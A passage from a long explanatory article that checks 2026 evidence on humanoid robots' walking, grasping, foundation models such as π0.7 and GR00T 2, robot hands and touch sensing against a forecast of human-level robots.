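Trade show demonstrations were less demanding. At CES in January, Boston Dynamics' Atlas walked around a stage for several minutes and waved at the crowd, according to *Future of autonomous driving and robots just went up a gear* (Davies, 2026). Another humanoid at the show gave a preprogrammed wave.

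Dances and acrobatics are harder to judge by eye. In motion tracking, the choreography comes from a recording, and the robot makes only the small corrections that keep it upright. Engineers can also concentrate practice on the difficult moments. *Extreme-RGMT* (2026), for example, divides each recorded movement into short segments and starts more practice attempts at those where the simulated robot fails or strays furthest from the recording. A clean flip is therefore good evidence of strong motors and fast balance control, but little evidence that the robot could decide when to jump, or land safely on a floor it hadn't practised for.

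### Walking on unfamiliar ground

Research trials are more useful than races because researchers count the failures. Zhang and colleagues sent a G1 back and forth over a 50-metre course with a slope, stairs and stepping stones. Each run covered about 200 metres, and any misstep ended it. The robot completed 6 of 10 runs. Two failed on the stones, one at the side edge of the stairs, and one when a 2 kg load swung from the hook that held it. The robot's foot is 21 cm long and the stones were 25 cm across, so a small error in foot placement could end a run.

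In simulation, the same controller had completed a similar course 10 times out of 10 in each direction, so simulated results can overstate reliability considerably. The controller did handle a curved staircase in an ordinary building, a shape that wasn't in its training. But a person wearing a headset steered the robot while the software controlled foot placement.

Trials later in the year went better. In June, *TAGA* (2026) reported five successes out of five on stairs, high platforms and narrow beams, and four out of five on stepping stones and 1.2-metre gaps. In August, *SOLO* (2026) reported a continuous 1.5 km outdoor route and a climb of more than 100 stairs in one run. *STEP* (2026), from November, reported the best figures. Its robot completed 98 of 100 trials with no human help during a crossing. It had no failures on 20 cm stairs or a 40 cm platform, so both failures came on a gap,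 randomly arranged stepping stones or stairs it took backwards without being able to see them.

Each group builds its own course and uses its own robot, so the jump from 60% to 98% isn't a reliable measure of progress. *STEP* also counted successes on single obstacles, while Zhang and colleagues counted whole courses. At 98% per obstacle, a robot would clear fifty in a row only about 36% of the time.

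The samples are also far too small to show human reliability. A robot that succeeds in all twenty trials could still have a true failure rate as high as one in seven. Suppose a person climbs ten flights of stairs a day and falls once a year, or once in 3,650 flights. A robot would have to climb about 11,000 flights without a fall before researchers could be reasonably confident that it was as good, and none of these papers describes a test close to that size.

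*UniReLo* (2026) tested recovery from falls, using one controller on a real G1 on a flat floor, gravel, grass and slopes of up to 15 degrees. The controller's training included all of these except grass. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot got up, resumed walking as commanded and didn't fall again. This standard is sensible because a robot can reach standing height with its feet so badly placed that it can't take a step.

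These trials mostly measure footing, but a workplace requires more. Fern told Scientific American that a scientifically interesting test would put a robot in "a brand-new location" and have it cross a crowded market without hitting anyone. No robot in the Beijing race did this. A robot guide dog at the same event did lead a blind man through dense crowds and narrow passages, according to Li, so navigation may be easier to solve than the race suggests. But the guide dog wasn't a humanoid, and Zhang and colleagues point out that four-legged robots are inherently more stable, while a humanoid has to place its feet precisely.

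Carrying a load makes balance even harder. In Zhang and colleagues' test, three of five runs with a 2 kg load succeeded, the same as without it. That is encouraging, but five runs are too few to conclude much from, and many warehouse boxes are heavier.

### Playter's objection

At CES, Robert Playter dismissed athletic demonstrations, although he heads the company best known for videos of them. "We were doing 'YouTube-video parkour' 10 years ago," he said, adding that "the hard stuff is useful work", as quoted in Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026). This view suited him commercially, since he was about to sell Atlas to factories, but Fern and Brooks make much the same point without a humanoid to sell. Brooks argues that people see a robot perform one feat and assume it has the general competence that a human would need for it. A person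 who can run a half-marathon can also walk through a crowd, but a robot that can do the first can't necessarily do the second.

Useful work arguably depends on robust movement. Zhang and colleagues argue that walking over varied terrain while carrying something distinguishes a humanoid from a robot with arms on wheels. If a humanoid keeps falling on stairs, a customer would do better to buy the wheeled robot. Some of the racing technology may also carry over to ordinary work. In PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* (2026), an Honor engineer named liquid cooling and structural reliability as candidates for industrial use.

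Making robots move athletically has also become much cheaper. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, helped build a two-legged robot that ran five kilometres outdoors in 2021. He says teams around the world now reproduce the approach at a fraction of the cost. More engineers can therefore start with a robot that already walks and work on other problems.

The reply is correct but incomplete, and it supports Playter's ranking of the difficulties. Hurst's company has spent much of the past two years getting Digit to operate safely in a warehouse, long after its founders had solved running. Warehouse work also requires mostly slow, careful movement. Far more jobs need a robot that can stop than one that can run 100 metres in under nine seconds.

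This evidence clearly meets only the single-skill reading of "human-level", one of the four. Humanoids outran the best human athletes on prepared courses, first in April, eight months before Huang's deadline. Climbing an ordinary staircase may also meet that reading, but the trials are too small to tell. The general-tasks reading requires a robot to do something useful once it reaches its destination, which a race doesn't test. None of these results measures a worker's output or common use, which the other two readings require.

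## Checking grasping and general tasks, and how to read a demonstration

Huang expected robots to master large movements and grasping once they had mastered locomotion. They improved a lot at these skills in 2026, though many of the best results came from mechanical arms on tables or wheeled bases rather than from humanoids. Those results are still relevant to his forecast because developers can use the same kind of software for arms and humanoids. But a humanoid's job is harder because it has to keep its balance while it reaches.

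### How a robot foundation model works

A robot foundation model receives camera images, an instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints, and it outputs movement in short stretches. π0.7, from the American start-up Physical Intelligence, is a useful example because Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) explain in *π0.7* how they built it and where it falls short.

Its largest part is a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from a vast number of images and texts what things look like and what people call them. Physical Intelligence started from a Google model with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. This "backbone" lets a robot respond to a request for something to eat soup with, although nobody has programmed a link between soup and spoons. The backbone receives pictures from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, and some frames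 from the previous few seconds so the robot can keep track of what it has done.

A smaller network, the "action expert", turns the backbone's output into a chunk of 50 small movements. Most of the tested robots make 50 movements a second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then switches to a new chunk based on fresh images. Chunks keep the movement smooth while the computer is busy, and replacing them early lets the robot react when a cup slips.

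The action expert starts each chunk as random numbers and adjusts them in five rounds until they form a plausible movement. This method is used because most tasks have several good solutions. A person can pick up a mug by the handle or by the rim, but a robot whose network learned the average of the two would reach for a point between them and might grasp neither.

In training, engineers adjust the network to make this quantity as large as possible, on average, over all the recorded examples:

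*log π(a | o, C)*

Here *a* is the movement in the example, *o* is what the cameras and joint sensors had recorded up to that point, and *C* is the context, such as the instruction. π(*a* | *o*, *C*) is the probability that the network assigns to that movement in that situation. The network learns to imitate the examples, so the result depends heavily on their quality. Unlike the training of a walking controller, which rewards staying upright, this formula includes no reward for finishing the task.

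Ai and colleagues keep the bad examples that others usually throw away, and add labels to the context for how long the attempt took, how good it was on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, they always request a 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. They tested this on laundry by training models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their examples, and on all of them. The model kept improving as worse examples were added if they were labeled, but could get worse if they weren't.

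The context can also include a picture of the goal. The instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to hold the handle, so a separate model generates an image of what the cameras should see a few seconds later, and π0.7 outputs movements to match it. The robot gets a new picture at least every four seconds.

Nvidia's GR00T 2 takes the idea further. π0.7 is a vision-language-action model, which turns images and words into movement. GR00T 2 is a world action model, which predicts both the movement and the video that would result from it. Nvidia argues that the older kind recognises a mug but does not learn what happens to it when the gripper closes, or how a towel folds. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, an earlier Nvidia world action model, and reports that in tests on real robots it generalised to new tasks and places more than twice as well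 as the best vision-language-action models. "Zero-shot" means the robot attempts a task without having practised it.

### Where the training examples come from

Chatbot developers could start with text that was already online, but nobody had a comparable stock of robot movements. To train RT-1, an influential model from 2022, engineers recorded 130,000 examples of more than 700 tasks, using 13 robots over 17 months. RT-1 then achieved a 97% success rate on the tasks in its training, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). Since high scores on familiar tasks are not new, the scores to look for in 2026 are those for tasks, objects and places that were not in the robot's training.

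Teleoperation produces the most directly useful examples because the robot records its camera images and exact joint movements, but it is slow and expensive. In 2026 many developers turned to first-person video of people doing chores with cameras on their heads and no robot present. Liu (2026), in *具身智能规模化前夜*, says this became one of the industry's main methods after Nvidia promoted it, but notes that converting the videos into movements for a particular robot is still costly. A human hand and a robot's gripper are different shapes, and a video doesn't include motor commands.

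GR00T 2's training data contains 17 times as much human video as teleoperation, which shows how far the balance has shifted. Yi (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that the data includes about 403,000 hours of first-person human video (46 years of continuous viewing), 10,000 hours of people working with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation.

The third source is simulation, which is becoming useful for manipulation as well as walking. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, reports that researchers use it to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components. Developers can also generate examples with a video model. In Nvidia's DreamGen method, they adapt a video model to a particular robot, generate clips of that robot doing new things, work out which joint movements would produce each clip, and train on the result. The Robot Report describes DreamGen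 as a way to avoid collecting new demonstrations for every task and place.

### π0.7 in kitchens it had never seen

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on robot arms with two-jawed grippers, some on fixed stands and some on wheeled bases. None of the robots had legs or human-like hands.

On tasks in its training data, such as making espresso, folding laundry and building cardboard boxes, a single π0.7 model did about as well as models the company had tuned separately for each task. It also folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour than they did. This is a step towards generality, which is useful because a household would rather have one robot than one for each chore. But Ai and colleagues compare throughput only with their own specialist models, not with a person, so these results provide little evidence about human-level speed.

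The test closest to the general-tasks reading of Huang's forecast took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions in a row, such as to tidy up, open furniture or wipe up spills. π0.7 followed far more of them than its two predecessors. The score is the share of instructions it followed, which is a more generous measure than the share of jobs it finished. A robot that follows 90% of instructions would complete only about 59% of five-instruction jobs if its errors were independent.

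Ai and colleagues also tested whether the robot followed instructions or merely repeated what it had seen in training. In the training data, rubbish always went into the bin and dishes into a tub. They told the robot to do the opposite. Earlier models tended to sort things as they had in training, while π0.7 was much better at following the reversed instruction.

Overall, they say success rates are often above 90% for familiar tasks and 60–80% for new tasks or familiar tasks on a new kind of robot. They admit that with so much training data they can't be sure which tasks are really new, because something similar may appear under another label. They argue that whether a robot invents a skill or recombines old ones hardly matters in practice, as long as the user can ask for the task. That seems right for a user, but the 60–80% may be too optimistic for tasks unlike anything in the data.

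The paper reports that π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time at folding a T-shirt with a pair of industrial arms that had never folded anything. Physical Intelligence had collected its folding examples on smaller, lighter arms. Ten expert teleoperators, with an average of 375 hours of experience, succeeded 80.6% of the time on the same industrial arms, which were also unfamiliar to them.

At folding laundry, the robot matched people who were working through a machine with pincers for hands, which they hadn't used for this before. The same people would presumably fold a T-shirt with their own fingers nearly every time. The result is good evidence that the software is no longer much worse than a human operator at controlling those arms, and therefore that the arms and grippers are a large part of what limits the robot. The experts still got further on average, completing 90.9% of the steps against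 the robot's 85.6%.

π0.7 could not do longer new tasks from the overall instruction alone. It would not have managed to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer that way, since the job can take five minutes and many stages, but it could do it when a person talked it through each step ("pick up the sweet potato", "open the air fryer"). Physical Intelligence then trained a second model on those spoken steps, and this model could give the instructions about as well as the person had. Someone still had to teach the robot each new job of this kind, but they could do it by talking to it, which is a big improvement on recording hundreds of demonstrations.

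### GR00T 2 and fifty new tasks

Nvidia introduced GR00T 2 at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin on 9 November 2026, according to The Robot Report. Talla's cautious briefing in Seoul took place the same day.

The numbers support both the excitement in Austin and the caution in Seoul. Nvidia tried GR00T 2 on 50 tasks the robot had never done. According to Yi, it succeeded 40% of the time with no practice, 71% after one demonstration of each task and 95% after five. The five demonstrations came to less than three minutes of robot data, and the extra training took about half an hour on one graphics card.

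Learning a task to 95% success in an afternoon would have seemed remarkable a few years ago. But the relevant success rate for a robot given an instruction in an unfamiliar house is 40%, so it fails more often than it succeeds. The rate after one demonstration is arguably the fairest comparison with people, because employers also show new workers what to do. The robot still fails 29% of the time after that demonstration, and employers would soon replace a worker who failed that often at a simple task.

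Two further experiments tested whether the robot could learn a task without demonstrations of that task on its own hardware. The robot learned to line a funnel with filter paper and wet it, a chemistry task, only from watching people, and succeeded 65% of the time. A small mechanical arm called the YAM assembled a toy truck 60% of the time after training on examples people recorded with hand-held grippers. In both cases the robot already had general movement data for its own hardware.

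Nvidia got its best scores by using a reasoning model to direct GR00T 2. The reasoning model planned the job, checked progress and called on other tools when a part fell, while GR00T 2 did the grasping and inserting. In continuous assembly of three kinds of toy, with 100 attempts at each, the pair succeeded 97 or 98 times, compared with 71 to 84 for GR00T 2 alone. The reasoning model prevented most of the failures by detecting and correcting problems. A hundred attempts is a decent sample for robotics, but 97 successes are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as about one in twelve, and the test covered only specific toys that Nvidia chose.

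GR00T 2 Turbo, a version for humanoids, runs on the computer inside a Unitree G1. It produces a new prediction about eight times a second, which is quick enough for practical use, and a faster whole-body controller turns these predictions into balanced movement. The success rates for the filter paper and the truck are weak evidence of how often a G1 would manage the same jobs while standing on two legs.

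### Chatbots that control robots

In the autumn, a general-purpose AI model unexpectedly did better than most models built specially for controlling robots on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Anthropic released the model, Claude Fable 5.2, mainly for programming and reasoning, on the day that Nvidia introduced GR00T 2. Yi reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 27.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 29.8%.

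In an Nvidia study from October, Astra, with the help of additional software, completed 74.8% of tasks on a different simulated benchmark, RoboLab-120, ahead of several specialised robot models. But it took an average of 18.56 seconds to work out each action, about 150 times as long as GR00T 2 Turbo. At that pace, a task with 30 actions would involve more than nine minutes of waiting, and a person watching would not call the robot human-level, however sensible its decisions were.

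This weakness may not last, because models tend to get faster. The two kinds can also work together, as they did in the toy test. For example, a slow model can determine that the dishes need washing while a fast one controls the robot's grip on the plate.

### What the benchmarks show

Developers choose the tasks in their own papers, so success rates from different papers are rarely comparable. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, but developers can train for it. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists two revised versions of LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark. The full title of one, *LIBERO-PRO*, includes the aim of evaluation "beyond memorization".

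MolmoSpaces, a public benchmark from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is harder. In early December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*, a news aggregator, listed a score of 20.5% for π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, and 30.8% for Ash-Droid, a version of it that the firm Multiverse Computing had made 60% smaller. Shrinking a model doesn't normally improve it, so the most likely explanation is that the firm's extra training suited the benchmark. That is a reason not to treat small differences in scores as differences in general ability.

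NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* names GR00T 2 as the current leader and also ranks it first on RoboArena. RoboArena tests real robots at different sites, so it's harder for a developer to prepare for one particular table and camera. First place shows only that GR00T 2 beats the other models, and its success rate could be 35% or 90%. Absolute scores are available for the older models on MolmoSpaces, where they failed at least two tasks out of three on a test that nobody had arranged around their strengths.

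### How to read a demonstration

Most people form their opinion of robots from videos, and few videos come with a success rate. Five questions help:

1. Did the robot's own software control it, or did a person?
2. Is the video at normal speed?
3. How many takes did the makers film?
4. Had the robot practised this task, with these objects, in this place?
5. Who was standing nearby, and what did they do?

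The first question has more than two answers. When a person talked π0.7 through using the air fryer, the robot made every movement itself, but the person planned the steps. A caption could accurately call the control autonomous, so a viewer should also ask who decided each step.

Playback speed is the easiest thing to check, because careful companies label it. In Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), a clip of robots that the company Actor uses in Utah is labeled "Playback: 2x speed", so the robots actually move half as fast as they appear to. Without a label, viewers can check whether falling objects, pouring liquids or people in the background move unnaturally fast.

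The number of takes matters more than most viewers realise. If a robot succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one good take in *k* attempts is *1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*. GR00T 2 succeeded in 40% of its attempts at new tasks. At that rate, five tries would produce at least one success about 92% of the time. A single clip therefore shows little more than that success is possible. An uncut hour of footage would be far more informative, even with some failures.

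Viewers usually can't tell from the footage whether a room or its objects are new to the robot. An ordinary-looking kitchen may be where the robot practised for a month. The most useful statement a company can make is that neither the room nor the objects were in the training data, as Ai and colleagues stated for their six rooms.

The people standing nearby matter because they may be resetting objects or freeing a stuck gripper, which both count as interventions. They may also be holding the emergency stop, which is normal safety practice and shouldn't count against the robot.

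Claude Fable 5.2 was released with one of the year's more striking videos, in which the model controls a real robot that handles a Rubik's cube, unscrews a bottle cap and draws. On the first question, the video is impressive because a model known for writing code was in control. On the second, Astra's 18.56 seconds per action is a reason for caution about this type of model in general, because cutting out the pauses would make a very slow robot look fluent. On the third, Yi points out that Anthropic has not published systematic success rates for the real robot, so viewers can't tell whether it manages the bottle cap nearly every time or did so once. The simulated score of 64.9% is better evidence of Fable 5.2's ability than the video.

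Announcements need similar care, because a launch doesn't prove that a robot will stay in useful work. In October 2025, Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a warehouse system that coordinates several robotic arms. According to an update dated 25 February 2026 to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations but has kept the underlying technology.

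### The World Robot Conference in Beijing

A live show ought to be more reliable than a video, because the audience sees everything at normal speed and nobody can edit out the failures. That made the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing a good test. Makers had their robots sort goods, fold clothes, make coffee and do production-line work, instead of the dancing and somersaults they had shown before.

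Liu found few robots at the stands that worked steadily. Engineers stood beside the robots, making adjustments. Most of the demonstrations that worked were not very efficient, and the robots had more trouble with more complicated tasks. The household demonstrations were mostly unusable. Many supposed applications still relied on remote control, and some makers had brought equipment into the hall to collect training data for a performance tailored to their stand.

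That last practice shows why the question about novelty matters. A robot that has practised on the same table, under the same lights and with the same shirts may do well all week and then fail in the hotel across the road, and visitors would have no way of knowing that. But crowds, poor wireless connections and constantly changing light also make a trade fair hard for a robot, so some of these machines probably work better in their makers' laboratories.

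Liu writes favourably about Nvidia. The article mainly argues that the company is building the tools the whole industry needs, and it ends by comparing Nvidia with the people who laid the electricity grid. Wang Xingxing, the founder and chief executive of Unitree, also had reason to be optimistic, since he plans to sell tens of thousands of robots. But he told the conference that factories had not adopted robots widely because the robots were less efficient than people and generalised poorly. He is unlikely to have invented a problem that could hurt his sales.

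### Does more data solve the problem?

Developers accept most of these criticisms but reply that the trend matters more than the current level. They argue that success in new settings is rising quickly as training data grows, and that human video makes the data cheap. NVIDIA says that in work on an earlier model, GR00T N1.7, increasing human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion. It calls this the first scaling law for robot dexterity, meaning a regular relationship between the amount of data and performance. Scaling laws gave AI companies the confidence to spend billions on chatbots.

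Published results for new tasks or objects, with no practice on them, look like this:

| Date | Model | Robot | What was new | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GR00T N1 | GR-1 humanoid | objects | 0% |
| 2025 | GR00T N1.5 | GR-1 humanoid | objects | 15% |
| April 2026 | π0.7 | arms | tasks, or the task on that robot | 60–80% |
| November 2026 | GR00T 2 | not a single type | tasks | 40% |

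Robots have obviously improved since early 2025, but we can't calculate a rate of improvement from the table. Scores fell between April and November 2026 only because the tests got harder. The table's only humanoid results are also its oldest and lowest. NVIDIA raised the GR-1's score from 15% to 55% by training the model on human videos that included the new objects, so the 55% doesn't measure performance on objects the model had never encountered.

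Experiments that change only the amount of data are better evidence, and their results support the developers. As Nvidia added human video to GR00T 2's training, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%. This measure counts partly finished tasks, so the rate of full success would be lower. Still, training on videos that people filmed of themselves doing chores made a robot noticeably better at using its own arms, which was far from certain in advance.

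The difficulty is getting from 70% to 99%. Going from 50% to 70% removed two fifths of the shortfall. If each further increase in video of the same proportion removed another two fifths of what remained, the model would need about seven more increases to reach 99%. Even if each increase only tripled the amount of video, seven would take the total from 403,000 hours to almost 900 million. According to Liu, the Chinese retailer JD.com has announced a plan to collect 10 million hours of data. Even that ambitious total would cover fewer than three of the seven triplings. This is a rough calculation, and the gains from more video could turn out larger or smaller, but it suggests that volume alone won't produce a reliable robot soon.

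The kind of data seems to matter at least as much. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied 20% of its robot data and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse on new tasks, although both had the same amount of data. For GR00T 2, a few minutes of demonstrations of the actual task raised success from 40% to 95%. This was a bigger gain than Nvidia got from adding human video, though on a different measure.

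That is encouraging for anyone who wants a robot for a particular job, but less so for the general-tasks reading of Huang's forecast, which requires the robot to work in places where nobody has collected data. *MotorMind* (2026), a September paper on controlling robots with general-purpose models, describes robot models as still limited by the movements in their training data and usually needing new demonstrations for new settings. Physical Intelligence's own product fits this description. The service it opened to developers in October lets them upload their own data and tune a model for their application.

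The company explained why that month, saying, "Real-world robotic applications are not easy" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion for a firm without revenue, so they evidently believe in the trend. They may well be right about the next several years, but Huang's deadline was December 2026, and in November the best published result for Nvidia's newest model on 50 untried tasks was 40%.

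## Checking hands, touch and fine motor skills

Huang put fine motor skills last in his order. Most of this year's successes didn't depend on them. A running robot doesn't need fingers, and the arms that folded laundry and tidied kitchens had two-jawed grippers. Plugging in a cable or doing up a button takes more delicate hardware, which engineers still struggle to build.

### Why a hand is hard to build

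A dexterous hand needs about 20 independent movements in a space the size of a person's hand. Makers sometimes quote a higher number because they count every joint, even those that only follow another. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) mostly counts active joints, the ones a robot can move independently. A common cheap design has about 12 joints but only 6 active ones, so its fingers do little more than curl and straighten. The most advanced hands of 2026 have 20 to 22 active joints.

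Extra joints seem to help. Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and reported that hands with 17 to 21 active joints had 15–38% higher rates of stable grasping than simpler hands, with little further benefit above 23. Xiaomi makes a 21-joint hand, so it benefits from this result.

More joints mean smaller motors. Those in an advanced hand are typically 6 to 8 mm across, and a motor that size delivers little power. Ignoring friction, the power *P* limits the force *F* and speed *v* of the fingertip:

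*P = F × v*

If 3 watts reach the fingertip, it can push with 15 newtons (roughly the weight of 1.5 kg) while moving at 20 cm a second, or with 30 newtons at half that speed. Changing the gears can increase force or speed, but not both at once.

Heat also limits a robot hand's grip. A motor's force rises in proportion to the current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so gripping twice as hard produces four times the heat. Even when the hand does no mechanical work, as when it holds a heavy tool in place, its motors keep heating up, and the hand has little room for cooling.

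Engineers can put a motor at each finger joint, which makes the fingers easy to control but limits their strength. Or they can put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cords called tendons, much as human muscles do. This allows bigger motors, but tendons rub, stretch and go slack, so over time the same turn of the motor moves the finger differently. According to patent analyses that Pei cites, Tesla's latest Optimus hand has this layout, with 25 motors in each forearm. Rigid rods are stronger and cheaper than either design, but they usually force several joints to move together.

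Pei lists these makers' figures for three current hands:

| Hand | Active joints | Drive | Force | Claimed lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuji Hand | 20 | motor at each joint | about 15 N per fingertip | over 300,000 grasps |
| DexHand021 Pro | 22 | tendons | 50 N | over 300,000 cycles |
| Linkerbot O6 | 6 | rods | over 30 N per finger | not given |

Makers measure force in different ways, so the column can't be used to rank the hands. A wide range of grasps can also make a hand look more capable than it is. One open-source design with 16 active joints can form all 33 grasps in a standard list, but each fingertip pushes with only about 2 newtons.

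### How long hands last

Pei calls durability the first bottleneck for putting robot hands to work. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, and makers rate the leading hands for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. At that pace, a hand would reach its rating in one to two months. Even the million-cycle hands that Pei thinks industry will need would reach their rating in about four months.

The Wuji Hand costs about $16,000. If it lasted exactly 300,000 grasps, each grasp would cost about 5 cents, and a day's work with one hand would cost $430 to $530. That is more than many warehouse workers earn in a day, and it doesn't include the rest of the robot. The cost could be lower, because a hand may outlast its rating and a repair may be cheaper than a replacement. It could also be higher, because makers don't always say how heavy the test objects were. Pei relays reports from integrators,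 which install robots for customers, that some popular hands failed after about 50 grasps of a 5 kg object.

Prices are at least falling. Unitree sells a hand with 22 active joints for about $6,500, while the Shadow Dexterous Hand, long a standard in research, costs over $100,000. Some designers also plan for damage. The joints of ORCA, an open-source tendon-driven hand, dislocate before they break. ORCA ran for 10,000 cycles without failing, which is a good result for a laboratory but equivalent to only about one day of use in a warehouse.

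### What touch does for people

Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb from an anaesthetic. She repeatedly fails to pick a match out of the box, then fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table. When she gets hold of a match, she fumbles to turn it the right way round. She lights it, but takes four times as long.

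The experiment tested one person on one task, so the factor of four isn't a general measure of how much touch helps. She could still see and still feel the rest of her hand, so the difference came from her fingertips alone. The experiment also supports the other side a little, because she eventually managed the task by sight.

Fingertips are useful because they contain several kinds of sensor. Brooks cites a count of about 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors in the hairless skin of a hand, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle indentation, which reveals shape and texture. Others detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, which lets a person tighten their grip before dropping it. Still others respond when the skin stretches. Separate sensors in the muscles and tendons measure how far each muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

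### How robots sense touch

The cheapest touch sensors, which makers prefer for mass production, are thin skins whose electrical resistance changes under pressure. Capacitive sensors measure the changing gap between two conducting layers, and magnetic ones detect how far a small magnet in a soft skin has moved. The most detailed sensors use a tiny camera behind a soft gel to film the gel as it deforms. Software then works out how deep the dent is and how far marks on the gel have shifted sideways, an early sign of slipping.

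Xiaomi's hand has 1,500 sensing points, less than a tenth of the human count, and most robot sensors respond to fewer kinds of contact than skin does. A simple pressure skin may miss sideways pull. Formats also differ so much that data from one maker's hand may be useless for training another's. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that touch technology is far less advanced, more expensive and more delicate than cameras.

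Robots may need far fewer than 17,000 receptors, however. In one study that Pei cites, researchers cut the sensors on a Shadow hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93% of its performance. The number needed depends on the task, so designers of a general-purpose hand can't cut its sensors to suit a single task.

### Brooks's argument against learning from video

Brooks published his essay on 26 September 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills is ‘pure fantasy’*). In it, he attacks a popular plan to film people using their hands, train a large network on the video, and wait for dexterity to emerge. He names two companies that were following this plan. Figure had announced that it would teach its robots from first-person video, and Tesla was reportedly moving from teleoperation to workers with cameras on their helmets and backpacks.

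The plan relies on an analogy with speech recognition, image recognition and chatbots, where huge amounts of data beat hand-written rules. Brooks replies that in all three cases, people had already worked out how to present the data. Speech software splits sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image networks apply the same pattern detectors across a whole picture, an idea borrowed from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Chatbots receive text as word fragments chosen by how often they occur.

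People have recorded sound and pictures for well over a century, but nobody has a good way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back. A video shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed. On this view, even another million hours of video would still lack the data on touch.

Brooks also thinks the networks learn the wrong thing. Most learn to turn current sensor readings into the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and, by his account, investors have asked why it builds them when humanoids are coming.

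He has strong evidence that people depend on touch, but it is weaker evidence that robots need it too, because a robot might get the same information some other way.

### Fine tasks without touch

The best evidence for that possibility comes from a test that Brooks himself recommended. In September 2025, Holson proposed 15 household challenges for humanoids, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter. He chose many of them because he thought robots would need more than cameras and simple grippers to do them. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months.

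Its robots had pincers and no force sensors. Holson told Scientific American that a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, shows the rubber on the gripper bending and the object deforming. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife flexing and the bread squashing, and the network can learn from these cues how hard the robot is pressing. "I was wrong on all those counts," Holson wrote of his assumptions about touch and fingers, as quoted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

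The robots succeeded only 52% of the time on average, after less than nine hours of data collection for most tasks, according to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The company says it didn't do everything it could to raise that rate. Some failures came from the gripper, which was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool. Holson warned that a different table, lighting or sock might make the robot fail, but he cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

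These results refute the claim that such tasks require touch sensors, but not Brooks's claim about training on human video, because Physical Intelligence used demonstrations in which people controlled the robots directly.

The evidence on human video is mixed. *EgoScale* (2026) tested the approach on robots, including one with 22-joint hands, and Pei notes that both the model's predictions and task completion improved as the hours of video increased. The paper's scores give credit for partly finished tasks and usually come from only ten trials, so small differences between versions mean little. Pei also describes Liber-0, a project that found 10,000 hours of recordings from sensor gloves more useful than 2 million hours of web video. That fits Brooks's point that the kind of data matters more than the amount, but gloves also track finger positions much more accurately than video does, so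 touch data may not explain the result.

Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) added some of the missing information in *Dex-X* by reconstructing filmed hand movements in a physics simulator, which calculated the contact forces that the video had left out. They then trained a robot hand on both the movements and the forces. Better simulators should make this method more useful. Docca reports that Nvidia's latest tools can model cables, cloth and a strawberry giving way under a robot's grip.

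The companies Brooks criticised have added touch sensors. Pei lists them on the fingertips of both Tesla's newest Optimus hand and the Figure 03 hand, which can detect a force of about 3 grams. In early 2026 Figure, which had been betting on video, showed a four-minute autonomous task with 61 separate actions, and credited touch sensors and palm cameras for the delicate parts.

### Tests with and without touch

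If cameras can sometimes replace touch, it matters how much touch adds. Several groups measured this in 2026 by running similar software with and without touch.

In *TacInno*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used a real arm with a gel sensor on its gripper. *FELT* (2026) also used a real robot, for tasks such as inserting a tube and wiping with an eraser. Chen and colleagues used a five-fingered hand from Sharpa, where three of the team are based. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's general-purpose model control a simulated gripper.

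| Experiment | Task | Attempts per version | With touch | Without touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | four tasks, real gripper | 200 | 70.5% | 51.5% |
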